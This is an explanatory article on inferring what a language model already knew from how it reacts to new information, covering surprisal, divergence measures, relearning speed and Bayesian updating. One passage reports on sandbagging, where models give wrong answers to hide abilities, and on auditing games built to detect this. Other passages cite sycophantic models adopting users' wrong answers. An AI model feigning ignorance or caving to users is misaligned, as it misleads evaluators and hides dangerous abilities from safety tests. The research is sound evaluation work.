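# Inferring what a language model already knew from how it reacts to new information

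## The question and the measurements it rests on

A language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, called its training data. The companies behind the leading models do not share this data, so outsiders must infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular fact, document or exam question. One family of methods shows the model the information and measures how unexpected the text was, how much the model's answers change, or how quickly the model learns the information with further training. These measurements are hard to interpret because things other than prior knowledge can produce the same reaction.

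Suppose two copies of a model both name the wrong element for Myrorak, an invented name. A researcher then teaches both copies the right answer, zoridium, with the same two sentences, and one copy learns it faster. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, set up nearly this situation in a small open model. One copy had earlier trained on the statement that Myrorak's element is zoridium. The other had seen Myrorak with a registry code, and zoridium as the element of something else, but never the two together. Both then trained on a stream of new facts, which weakened the old answer. Across 192 facts like the one about Myrorak, the copy that had trained on the fact before needed about 0.7 fewer training updates to recover the answer. A fact new to the model took just under four updates.

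The two copies were not quite equal at the start, because the forgetting was only partial and the taught copy still leaned slightly towards the right answers. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared models that were more closely matched at the start. They took a model trained on English and Korean and trained it further until its outputs almost exactly matched those of a model that had seen only English. When both were then trained on Korean text, the model that had seen Korean before learned much faster, so two models can behave alike and still differ in what they retain from training.

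### Why asking the model does not settle it

Asking a model whether it knows a fact is simple but can give the wrong answer. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as monthly inflation figures and share prices. Each model picked a value from a short list and, in a separate question, picked a value together with a statement that it did or did not know the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose correctly 76% of the time on the facts that simple guessing rules could not solve, but it claimed to know only 38% of facts. When it said it did not know, it was still right 61% of the time, compared with about 27% by chance. For example, when asked for Intel's closing share price in January 2021, it selected "I do not know" but guessed the correct figure, 55.51. The smaller Qwen3-8B overstated its knowledge,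 claiming to know 71% of the facts but getting only 36% right.

Models are also unreliable about their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data end. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, gives its own cutoff as September 2021, while its answers to questions about dated events remain accurate until September 2023. One explanation the paper offers is that later training taught the model to be cautious about describing what it knows. Models learn to say "I don't know" through training, so the answer may not reflect what they know.

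The wording of the request also affects the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it said there was no public record of a meeting. When the prompt gave its knowledge cutoff as November 2023, it answered correctly with 15 November. The model may have remembered the meeting, but the researchers point out that the press had discussed a November visit in October, so it may have guessed.

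### Three senses of knowing

Researchers have not agreed on what it means for a language model to know something. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) argues that they use the word haphazardly, and its survey found that philosophers and computer scientists prefer different definitions. Interpreting a model's reactions requires separate names for three senses of "know."

Exposure means that the text was in the training data, which does not imply anything about the model's present state. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models on text that included passages inserted a known number of times. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, tests found no sign that the finished model had memorised them.

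Even when the training data is available, deciding whether a model saw a text requires a rule for when two texts count as the same. The usual rule looks for a shared run of n tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed that the result depends heavily on the choice of n. They collected sequences that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. A stricter filter, which also deleted partial matches, reduced this to about 1%. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments explained many of the remaining completions, and others were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. A perfect completion is therefore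 good evidence that the model saw something similar, but weaker evidence that it saw that exact text.

Recall means that the model can produce the fact when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as fully recalled only if the model usually answers each of four questions about it correctly, two in the direction of the original text and two reversed. A model that can say Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first gig there, does not have full recall by this standard.

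Storage means that the model contains the information, whether or not an ordinary question brings it out. Calderon and colleagues test for it by giving the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 supplied 95–98% of the facts this way, but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked inside the model instead. They asked Google's open model Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. "Volvo Buses" did not appear in 1,000 attempts. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, ranked "Volvo Buses" and the equally acceptable "Volvo" above every wrong answer. For about 7% of the study's questions, the probe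 ranked a correct answer first even though none appeared in 1,000 samples. Nobody observes storage directly, so the reliability of a claim that a fact is stored depends on the tool used to detect it.

### Probability, surprisal and perplexity

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything that came before. These probabilities add up to 1. To write, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step. To score an existing text, a researcher feeds it to the model and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

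Surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Here are invented probabilities for a four-token sentence, treating each word as one token:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Oasis | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| played | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Boardwalk | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the four token probabilities, 0.001. Its natural logarithm, −6.91, is the log-likelihood, which is the negative of the summed surprisals. The average surprisal is 6.91 ÷ 4 = 1.73, and perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 5.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among five or six tokens at each step.

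Suppose another model gives "Boardwalk", the token that carries the fact, a probability of 0.8 and leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged. Perplexity falls to 2.8. In a document of 400 tokens, the same change would lower perplexity by less than 1%, so an average over a long text can easily hide the one place where prior knowledge would show.

Summing surprisal can also rank answers differently from averaging it. In the Volvo example, the model gave "Volvo" a probability of 0.012 and "BMW Group" 0.001. After Gekhman and colleagues adjusted for length, which is equivalent to taking the inverse of perplexity, "BMW Group" scored slightly higher, 0.114 to 0.110. Zhou avoids the problem by comparing the same answer across different training histories, so its length cancels out.

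These scores detect traces of learning that don't appear in a model's answers. In one model that Wei and colleagues trained, inserted Wikipedia passages had measurably lower surprisal after four copies, but the model needed sixteen to reproduce them word for word. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, O'Neill (2026) followed facts that a model had learned from repeated statements but could no longer give in answer to any question. The statements kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training. However, plain, predictable prose has low surprisal for any competent model, so a low score alone cannot separate a text the model has seen from one that is easy to predict. Most of the work on membership inference, which means deciding whether a given text was in the training data, goes into distinguishing these two cases.

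### Telling in the prompt and telling by training

There are two ways to tell a model something. The first is to put the information in the prompt, the text that the model reads before answering. This leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged, so the effect lasts only while the information is in the prompt. Because the model can copy an answer straight from the prompt, a correct answer afterwards isn't a sign that it already knew the answer. How much the model's probabilities changed after it read the information might be a sign of earlier knowledge.

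Telling a model something by training it changes its weights. Each update adjusts them slightly to make the new text more probable, and the researcher measures how fast that happens. The timing of the measurement matters. In Zhou's experiment, the gap between the two copies was widest after about two updates and had almost disappeared by the sixteenth, because both had learned the answer by then. Because training also changes the model being tested, Zhou restored the same saved weights before teaching each fact.

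### What a tester needs access to

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Text only | Answers, stated confidence, how often an answer recurs over many attempts |
| Token probabilities | Surprisal, perplexity, log-likelihood, and their shift after a prompt |
| Weights | Probes, shifts after further training, speed of relearning |
| Training data | A direct check of exposure |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls text-only access black-box. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities or some activations, and white-box access adds everything else, including the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is a wide category, and companies have reason to be careful with it because token probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture.

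*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat information about training data separately. Keeping the two separate is more useful here because many developers publish a model's weights but keep its training data private. A tester can then run every measurement in the table without learning whether the verdict on exposure was right.

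More access to a model does not always make a test better. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to spot lies by four language models, first from the reply text, then from token probabilities, then from successively deeper layers of activations. Only the first layer of activations made a crucial difference. Deeper access sometimes did not help with kinds of lies that the detector had not been trained on.

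### Scoring a test

Most of these measurements produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff. For example, a test might give suspicion scores to nine documents. The four members, which were in the training data, score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and the five non-members score 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1. The member scores higher in 15 of the 20 possible member/non-member pairs, so the AUC (area under the curve) is 15/20, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Gekhman and colleagues grade a model's knowledge of a single question in much the same way. The Volvo question has two correct and four wrong answers, which make eight pairs. The correct answer scores higher in three of those pairs when ranked by the model's token probabilities, and in all eight when ranked by the probe.

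AUC summarizes the whole ranking, but a tester needs a threshold to make an accusation. In the nine-document example, a tester who accepts no false accusations must set the threshold above 8, and the test then catches one member in four (a true-positive rate of 25% at a false-positive rate of 0%). A tester who accepts falsely accusing one non-member in five can lower the threshold to just above 5 and catch three members in four (a true-positive rate of 75% at a false-positive rate of 20%).

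Even with a strict limit on false positives, most flagged documents can be non-members when members (documents in the training data) are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are members, and a test catches 10% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 10 members and 99 non-members, so about nine in ten flags are wrong.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model can rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it reports 99% confidence in every right answer and 90% in every wrong one, it has a perfect AUC but is badly overconfident. In the study by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5's claims about what it knew were informative in the ranking sense, since it was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it said it didn't know. Part of that gap only reflected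 the dates of the facts, and it shrank to 18 percentage points when the researchers compared facts from the same period. GPT-5's denials were still far too modest as statements about what it could answer.

### What the tests are for, and what mistakes cost

Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or close variants in the training data. A tester who misses it will mistake memory for ability. Wei and colleagues found that inserting a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks, with little or no benefit on questions the model had not seen. In finance, the same mistake costs money. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5, when told to answer as of a past date, got 82% of its supposed predictions right for the period its knowledge covered. Its accuracy on later events was 39%. An investor who trusted the higher figure would mistake hindsight for forecasting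 skill. A false alarm can lead people to discard a sound benchmark or accuse a developer of cheating. The same inference about what a model has seen also comes up in disputes over copyright and personal data, where a wrong conclusion affects a particular author, company or individual.

Hidden knowledge is information that a model holds but does not produce when asked in the ordinary way. Overlooking it is most serious after unlearning, when a developer has tried to remove a dangerous skill or somebody's private details and takes the model's failure to produce them as proof of success. As the Korean experiment shows, a little further training may bring the skill back. Seeing hidden knowledge where there is none wastes effort, because the developer tries to draw out a fact that the model never stored instead of adding training data or using a larger model.

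A model feigns ignorance when it gives wrong or empty answers to questions it could answer correctly. On capability tests, this is called sandbagging. A missed case could let a company release a model with a dangerous ability that its safety tests didn't detect. A false alarm holds back a model that is merely weak and mislabels its honest failures as deceit. Both errors are hard to avoid at present. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that hid an ability, and another team tried to identify them under time pressure. The auditors classified one model in five correctly, and two in five once they could train the models themselves. Harmless quirks also triggered several of the detection methods.

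## What a reaction can reveal in principle

A reaction is evidence of prior knowledge only if a model that already had the information would react differently from one that did not. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, predicts both reactions. It is simplest in terms of odds: the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.90, for example, is odds of 9 to 1. The rule multiplies the odds before the evidence (the prior odds) by the weight of the evidence to give the odds afterwards (the posterior odds):

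posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The weight of a statement as evidence depends on how reliable its source is. Suppose a source is right half the time on questions with ten options and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong ones. If A is correct, the source names A with probability 1/2. If A is wrong, it names A with probability 1/18. Its answer "A" should therefore get a weight of 9 to 1, the same as an answer from a source that is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions.

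### A worked example

Suppose this source names A to four models. Three of them weigh the source correctly, and the fourth gives it a weight of only 1.2 to 1.

| Model | Probability of A before | Probability of A after | Kullback–Leibler shift (nats) | Change in log-probability of A (nats) | Change in log-odds of A (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knower | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 2.20 |
| Ignorant | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.61 | 2.20 |
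| Confidently wrong | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.11 | 2.12 | 2.20 |
| Ignorant, low trust in the source | 0.10 | 0.118 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it here, we divide each possible answer's probability after the model is told the new information by its probability before, take the logarithm, multiply by the probability after, and add up the results for all the answers. For the ignorant model, this gives 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) calls this quantity the persuasion score of a piece of context, and its average over many contexts the susceptibility score.

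By this measure, the model that already knew the fact shifts little and the model that didn't know shifts a lot, as expected. But the confidently wrong model also shifts little, because a weight of 9 barely changes odds of 99 to 1 against. A small shift suggests that a model had a firm view, which may have been wrong. But the model that barely trusts the source shifts least of all, although it knew nothing.

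The choice of measure changes the ranking. The change in log-probability measures proportional growth, so the confidently wrong model ranks highest. Its probability for A rose more than eightfold, although it still gives A a low probability. Swapping "before" and "after" in the divergence formula also changes the ranking. The shifts become 0.13 for the knower, 0.37 for the ignorant model and 0.05 for the confidently wrong one, which now appears to move less than the knower. The change in log-odds is the same for the three models that trust the source equally, because it measures only the weight they gave the source, not what they knew.

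A tester who can see the model's starting probability and trusts it doesn't need to tell the model anything, since 0.90 on A already shows that it favours A. Telling the model the answer is useful when its starting answer may not reflect what it has stored, either because it can't recall a fact, because it is hiding one, or because the tester sees only text. Bayes' rule does not determine how such a model would react. If a model stores a fact but gives it a probability of 0.10, reading the answer might raise that probability sharply, or the model might react exactly like a model that never stored the fact.

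The tester's own conclusion follows the same rule. Suppose small shifts occur in 80% of cases where a model knew the answer and in 40% of cases where it did not. A small shift is then twice as likely if the model knew. Observing one raises a 50% probability that the model knew to 67%, but a 10% probability only to 18%. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses this reasoning to assess whether a model's belief is structured, given that it answers both a target question and neighbouring questions correctly. According to the paper, the exact probabilities are not observable in practice. For the same reason, a tester usually needs models with a known history to learn how often models that knew the answer, and models that did not, produce a given reaction.

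### What the tester must know or hold fixed

The size of a shift depends on both the model's starting belief and the weight it gives the source, so the tester cannot recover either one from the shift alone. In the example, the knower shifts by 0.07 nats, but an ignorant model would shift by the same amount if it gave the source a weight of about 2.6 to 1.

Trust varies widely between models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added claims to multiple-choice questions and varied who made them. When models had answered a question correctly, they adopted a suggested wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. In another comparison, the model had first got half the questions wrong, and on those the claim supplied the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's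 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. A tester who took resistance as a sign of knowledge would conclude that Opus 5 knew far more of the answers, when it may have been less willing to revise them. Shapira and colleagues note that the difference could also come from how firmly each model held its first answer.

To separate the effect of responsiveness from that of knowledge, researchers set 1,000 weights to zero in two small open models, choosing weights that supported giving in to users. The models recalled facts about as well as before, but they shifted less when experts, reference works or tools contradicted them, even when the correction was right. The size of a shift can therefore change without any comparable change in what the model knows.

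A tester comparing sources also has to keep the plausibility of the message constant. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) does this by setting equally plausible facts against each other, and it also controls for their order. Showing a model its own earlier answer can also affect how much it appears to have known. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o and o1-preview kept their first choice more often when it was visible in the prompt than when it was hidden.

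The predictability of the text affects the starting probability. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, showed that models rely more on how common each token is when the context offers few clues. They found a single direction in a model's output layer that encodes token frequencies, and measured how strongly each prediction relied on it. Llama 3.2 3B relied more on these frequencies to continue "we can find the" when the sentence began "In this world" than when it began "In the Louvre". An answer made of common words can therefore start with a higher probability for reasons unrelated to the fact. Larger models generally relied less on frequency, and Llama 3.1 70B even lowered the probability of common words when it had plenty of context, so the same starting probability can mean different things in different models.

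Some uncertainty would remain however much a model knew. A model that knows a coin is fair should still predict heads with a probability of 0.5 after it hears that another toss landed heads. It doesn't move, but it has no idea how the next toss will land. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this observation into a way to separate randomness from ignorance. They trained models to predict two independent answers to the same question and let them see one while predicting the other. A model that already knows how the answers are distributed gains nothing from the look. For a calibrated model, they proved that the expected squared gap between its probability for an answer and the true one is

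V = p × (p′ − p)

where p is the model's probability for the answer before it sees that answer given once, and p′ is its probability afterwards. For the fair coin, p and p′ are both 0.5 and V is zero. Now suppose the coin lands on one side 90% of the time and the model does not know which side. It again starts at 0.5, but one head should raise its prediction to 0.82. V is then 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, and the square root, 0.4, is the distance from 0.5 to the true probability of 0.9 or 0.1. This is the clearest formal support for the idea that a knower should not move. It depends on special training with pairs of genuine answers, however, and on calibration, which makes confidently wrong models rare.

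Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried a similar test without special training. They took prompts on which a small model was uncertain, showed it each prompt completed with one of its own guesses, and then asked it to complete the prompt again. They expected it to copy the guess more readily if it lacked a fact, as it might for "Vänern is the largest lake in", than if many continuations were acceptable, as for "Vänern is". They used a larger model's confidence to label which kind of uncertainty each prompt involved. For LLaMA models, the test separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the small model's initial uncertainty alone. For Pythia, another family of open models, it did little better than chance.

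The test relies on copying, which is a source of error in other designs. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a small model on artificial questions and found that including an answer in the prompt raised that answer's probability whether or not it was correct. In one comparison on LLaMA, removing the formatting markers that presented the hint and the question as separate documents lowered the AUC from 0.68 to 0.56. A tester can estimate the effect of copying by giving the model a false answer of similar length and plausibility as well as the true one. A model that doesn't know the answer should accept either about equally often.

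A model may also barely react to an answer because it can work it out. For example, a model that can multiply doesn't need to have seen "17 × 24 = 408" to find it unsurprising. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, generated fictional protein classes and experiments that no model could have seen in training. They gave models the relevant probabilities and asked them to identify a protein from test results. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B matched a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. A question that a model can solve from the information it is given is therefore a poor test of what it has seen before. Dates, names and arbitrary figures are better tests, although a model may guess even these from related facts.

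### Comparison with a twin that never saw the item

All these influences would cancel out if the tester could compare the model with a twin that had the same training except for the item in question. Both would find the wording equally predictable, trust the source equally and be equally able to work out the answer. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) made this comparison into a definition. Researchers train many models on random subsets of a dataset and measure how well each performs on a text x. The counterfactual memorisation of x is

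mem(x) = average performance of models trained with x − average performance of models trained without x

Suppose models trained on a sentence predict 70% of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 65%. Having seen the sentence accounts for five percentage points. The other 65 come from grammar, general knowledge and related documents.

The averages matter because two training runs on the same data also differ by chance. The original experiments used 400 trained models, according to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). The texts with the largest differences were mostly unconventional ones, such as passages in capitals, tables, lists and multilingual text. A method that needs less computation uses one pair of models trained in the same way on two halves of a dataset. *TRAP* (2026) notes that a single pair gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the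 effect of including x, because the result depends on how the data happened to be split and on chance in training.

If a model's training data is secret, nobody outside the company that built it can train such a twin, and training even one more leading model is very expensive. Open models with public training data, such as OLMo 2, make twin experiments possible, but the results may not apply to other models. Most practical tests therefore use a substitute, such as a different model, a reworded text, or a text written after the model's training data ended. Each substitute differs from a true twin in some way besides exposure. A different model may also have been trained on the text, and a newer text may cover less familiar subjects.

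Comparing a model with even a perfect twin measures the effect of a particular item, not knowledge of a fact. If a thousand other web pages state the fact, both twins will have learned it and the difference between their reactions will be close to zero. The definition also describes an average over training runs. To decide whether one particular model saw the item, the tester has to judge whether its reaction is more like those of models trained with the item or those of models trained without it, and the two sets of reactions may overlap heavily.

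Tests for hidden knowledge need a different comparison, such as Zhou's between two copies that differed mainly in whether they had learned the link between Myrorak and zoridium. A test for feigned ignorance needs a comparison with a model that really lacks the ability but otherwise behaves the same way.

### Do language models update like Bayesians?

The worked example assumes that models multiply odds correctly. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that had been pretrained but not trained as assistants. In one item, a speaker expressed a preference for reading "social observers" and then named a favourite author. The researchers divided the probability the model gave that preference for a reader of Jane Austen by the probability it gave for a reader of Shakespeare. Under Bayes' rule, learning of the preference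 should multiply the odds of Austen over Shakespeare by this ratio. Across 6,460 such comparisons, the expected and actual changes in log-odds correlated at 0.48 to 0.74, depending on the model, and larger models were generally more consistent.

However, all the models updated too little, moving only 0.30 to 0.48 units for each unit of change that their own probabilities implied. At the slope measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.46, a source that should count for 9 to 1 would count for only about 2.7 to 1, and the ignorant model in the example would reach only 0.23 instead of 0.50. A tester who expected full Bayesian updating would mistake part of this shortfall for prior knowledge. The largest model tested had about 15 billion parameters, and the shortfall may partly reflect the unusual phrases used as evidence.

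Other models and tasks produce the opposite error. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the probability of an outcome before and after they were given some evidence, and for how likely that evidence would be if the outcome were true or false. It then used Bayes' rule to calculate the final probability that the model's other answers implied. Some models overreacted and others underreacted. The paper also attributed an opinion either to the user or to an unnamed third party, and found shifts that depended on the user being the source. These shifts usually took models that already overreacted further from Bayes' rule, but they brought some that underreacted closer to it, so a shift of the right size can come from two errors that cancel out.

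Reasoning brings models much closer to the correct probabilities when the problem is explicit. Filbry and colleagues measured how far models' beliefs diverged from the probabilities computed by the exact program, both on the fictional proteins and in games of twenty questions. Without reasoning, every model strayed far from the correct probabilities after a few pieces of evidence. With reasoning, newer models came close to exact on the simpler protein problems, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions in twenty questions. On harder problems that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close once it could run code. These results show that current models can apply Bayes' rule when the prompt supplies the probabilities. They are weaker evidence about how models handle ordinary claims, where nobody tells the model how far to trust the source.

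Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities for related events were consistent. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule tested. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B's in one of 30. This makes before-and-after tests difficult, because separate conversations add inconsistency unrelated to the new information, while a single conversation leaves the first answer in view, which can keep the model from changing it.

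Beliefs can also drift when a model learns nothing new. A Bayesian should expect its future belief to equal its present one on average, since it would already have made any change it could foresee. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that models mostly met this condition over short runs of simulated coin tosses but broke it over longer ones. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ordinary multiple-choice questions by having Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in a row. The model's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing it five of its own independent answers beforehand removed most of the drift. A tester can measure this drift by repeating the question without the new information, then subtract it from the change seen with the information.

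Language models respond to the order of evidence even when that order carries no information and a Bayesian would ignore it. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the practical effect can still be small. After 256 random symbols, the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models differed from a Bayesian reference by 0.008 to 0.027 nats, less than the knower's shift in the worked example. On a harder task, continuing pairs of numbers after only 25 examples, the gap was 0.27 nats, which is large enough to hide the difference between a knower and an ignorant model.

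The result also depends on how and when beliefs are measured. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the beliefs that models stated during games with beliefs read from their internal activations. In early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely, but both became less consistent as the games went on. A test is therefore most likely to match the Bayesian prediction if it gives the model one piece of information and measures the change in belief immediately, preferably from its activations.

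## Stating a fact in the prompt and measuring the change

In the simplest test of this kind, the tester asks a model a question, then states the answer in the prompt and asks again. If the model's probabilities barely change, the tester concludes that the model already knew the answer. Researchers have measured the change in several ways since 2023. More recent experiments, in which researchers put false or irrelevant facts in the prompt, show how often the reaction depends on something other than what the model knows.

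### Entropy before and after

Pezeshkpour (2023), in *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p(a) × log p(a)

where p(a) is the model's probability for answer a. Entropy is zero when one answer has a probability of 1, and highest when all answers are equally likely. Pezeshkpour had models complete "Barack Obama is married to", first alone and then after a sentence stating that he is married to Michelle Obama. The measure is H(before) − H(after), and a result near zero suggests that the model already knew the fact.

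Entropy doesn't depend on which answer the probabilities favour. A model that switches from 99% on one name to 99% on another can have the same entropy before and after, and by this measure it already knew the second name. The measure also works poorly on the worked example from the previous section. If the ignorant model and the knower spread their remaining probability evenly over the other nine options, entropy falls by nearly the same amount for both, 0.51 nats for the ignorant model and 0.45 for the knower. If the confidently wrong model puts all its remaining probability on one wrong answer, its entropy rises by 0.23 nats, because the new information makes it less certain.

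Pezeshkpour therefore added the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a second measure. To test both measures on facts that a model knew to different degrees, Pezeshkpour trained two older models, BERT and T5, on statements with more and more words missing, from "John is married to Niki" to "Liam to Ava" to just "Noah". A good measure should rank the fact from the fuller statement as better known. The divergence did so for 74.5% of pairs in BERT and 67.8% in T5, and entropy scored about two points lower. The older method, which uses only the model's ranking of the correct answer, scored 51.6% and 30.9%. This is a narrow success, because the facts differed only in how much of a sentence the models had just trained on.

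The same study also trained the models on facts, and the results mostly agreed with those from stating the facts in the prompt. They differed mainly for facts about places and languages, such as a country's capital or official language. Many later studies rely on these same facts.

In a more practical test, InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, wrote paragraphs about well-known people and things. For birthplaces, the average divergence was lower when the model had stated the fact correctly (1.34) than when it had got it wrong (2.50), as it should be if the measure works. For capitals, the averages were 1.74 and 1.68, so the measure didn't separate correct statements from incorrect ones.

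### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du and colleagues turned the divergence into two scores, one for the statement and one for the thing it is about. For a context c, a question q about some entity and possible answers a, the persuasion score is

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

The susceptibility score averages this over many contexts, weighting each by its probability:

χ(q) = Σ p(c) × ψ(c, q) = H(A | q) − H(A | C, q)

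The right-hand side is the average fall in entropy, so susceptibility averages Pezeshkpour's single-statement measure over many statements. The two forms are equal if the model's answer without a context is the average of its answers across all contexts.

The experiment covered 122 relations, such as "capital of", from YAGO, a database of facts. Each relation had 50 real entities, such as the singer Adele, and 50 that GPT-4 had invented, such as Udo König. The researchers wrote 600 contexts per relation, some plain, some emphatic ("Definitely, the capital of…") and some negated, and paired them with two open questions and two yes-or-no questions. They tested six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data are public, so the researchers could also count how often an entity appeared near its answer in the data.

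In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no. The difference generally grew with model size. The 70-million-parameter model showed no significant difference, possibly because it was too small to have learned much about the real entities.

Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). More clearly, frequent pairs rarely had high susceptibility, while rare pairs could have high or low scores. A large average shift is therefore some evidence that a model had seen little of an entity, but a small shift can occur whether the model had seen a little or a lot.

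The mix of contexts may contribute to this. Each entity appeared in only six of the 600, so its susceptibility score is mostly an average over statements about other entities, which usually moved the answer less than statements about the entity itself. Depending on the model, contexts that named the entity were significantly more persuasive for 95–100% of relations with open questions and 83–100% with yes-or-no questions.

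Persuasion scores were harder to validate on yes-or-no questions than on open ones. Du and colleagues checked whether contexts that made the model give the stated answer scored higher than contexts that left its answer unchanged. The difference was significant in 59% of relations for open questions, but in only 34% for yes-or-no questions. With two possible answers, entropy starts low and has little room to change. The researchers also suspect that single words in a context interfere. For example, "not" may make "No" more likely whatever the question, and "definitely" may do the same for "Yes". Open questions are therefore better for inferring knowledge from a shift. However, the study looked only at the first token of each answer, which is a weakness even for open questions because a true and a false answer can begin with the same token.

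A divergence also measures the size of a change but not its direction. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a targeted score, which is the distance between the model's probabilities and a chosen answer before the context is added, minus the distance afterwards. In the basic version, this equals the answer's probability after the context minus its probability before. The distance can also take account of similar answers, so that moving the model's predicted film rating from 2 to 4 counts as progress towards a target of 5.

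Nguyen and colleagues asked the assistant model Qwen 2.5 7B 500 questions about official languages, each after a false statement. In some cases the false answer became much more likely without becoming the model's top choice. A tester who reads only the text would miss this change. The basic score barely distinguishes a model that knows the fact from one that is confidently wrong. In the worked example, the score is 0.09 for the knower and 0.07 for the confidently wrong model, compared with 0.40 for the ignorant model.

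### The in-context learning test

The test that Ahdritz and colleagues devised uses the model's own guesses as hints, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. It has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt on which it is uncertain, and record its most likely next tokens.
2. For each of these candidates, build a longer prompt that contains the original prompt completed with the candidate, a marker that separates documents, and the original prompt again.
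3. Measure the entropy of the model's next prediction for each longer prompt.
4. Take the lowest of these values. If it is close to zero, at least one hint made the model nearly certain, which suggests that it lacked a fact. If it stays high, many continuations were probably acceptable.

The researchers first checked that a language model could behave this way. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on questions written as strings of zeros and ones, where the first digit gave the type. For one type, each question's answer was chosen at random once and then fixed. For the other, the answer was chosen at random each time the question appeared. When the model could not answer a question of either type, its initial prediction was near 50–50. A hint then shifted its prediction on questions with fixed answers but not on those with random answers. However, the model could use the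 first digit to tell the types apart, and ordinary sentences have no such label.

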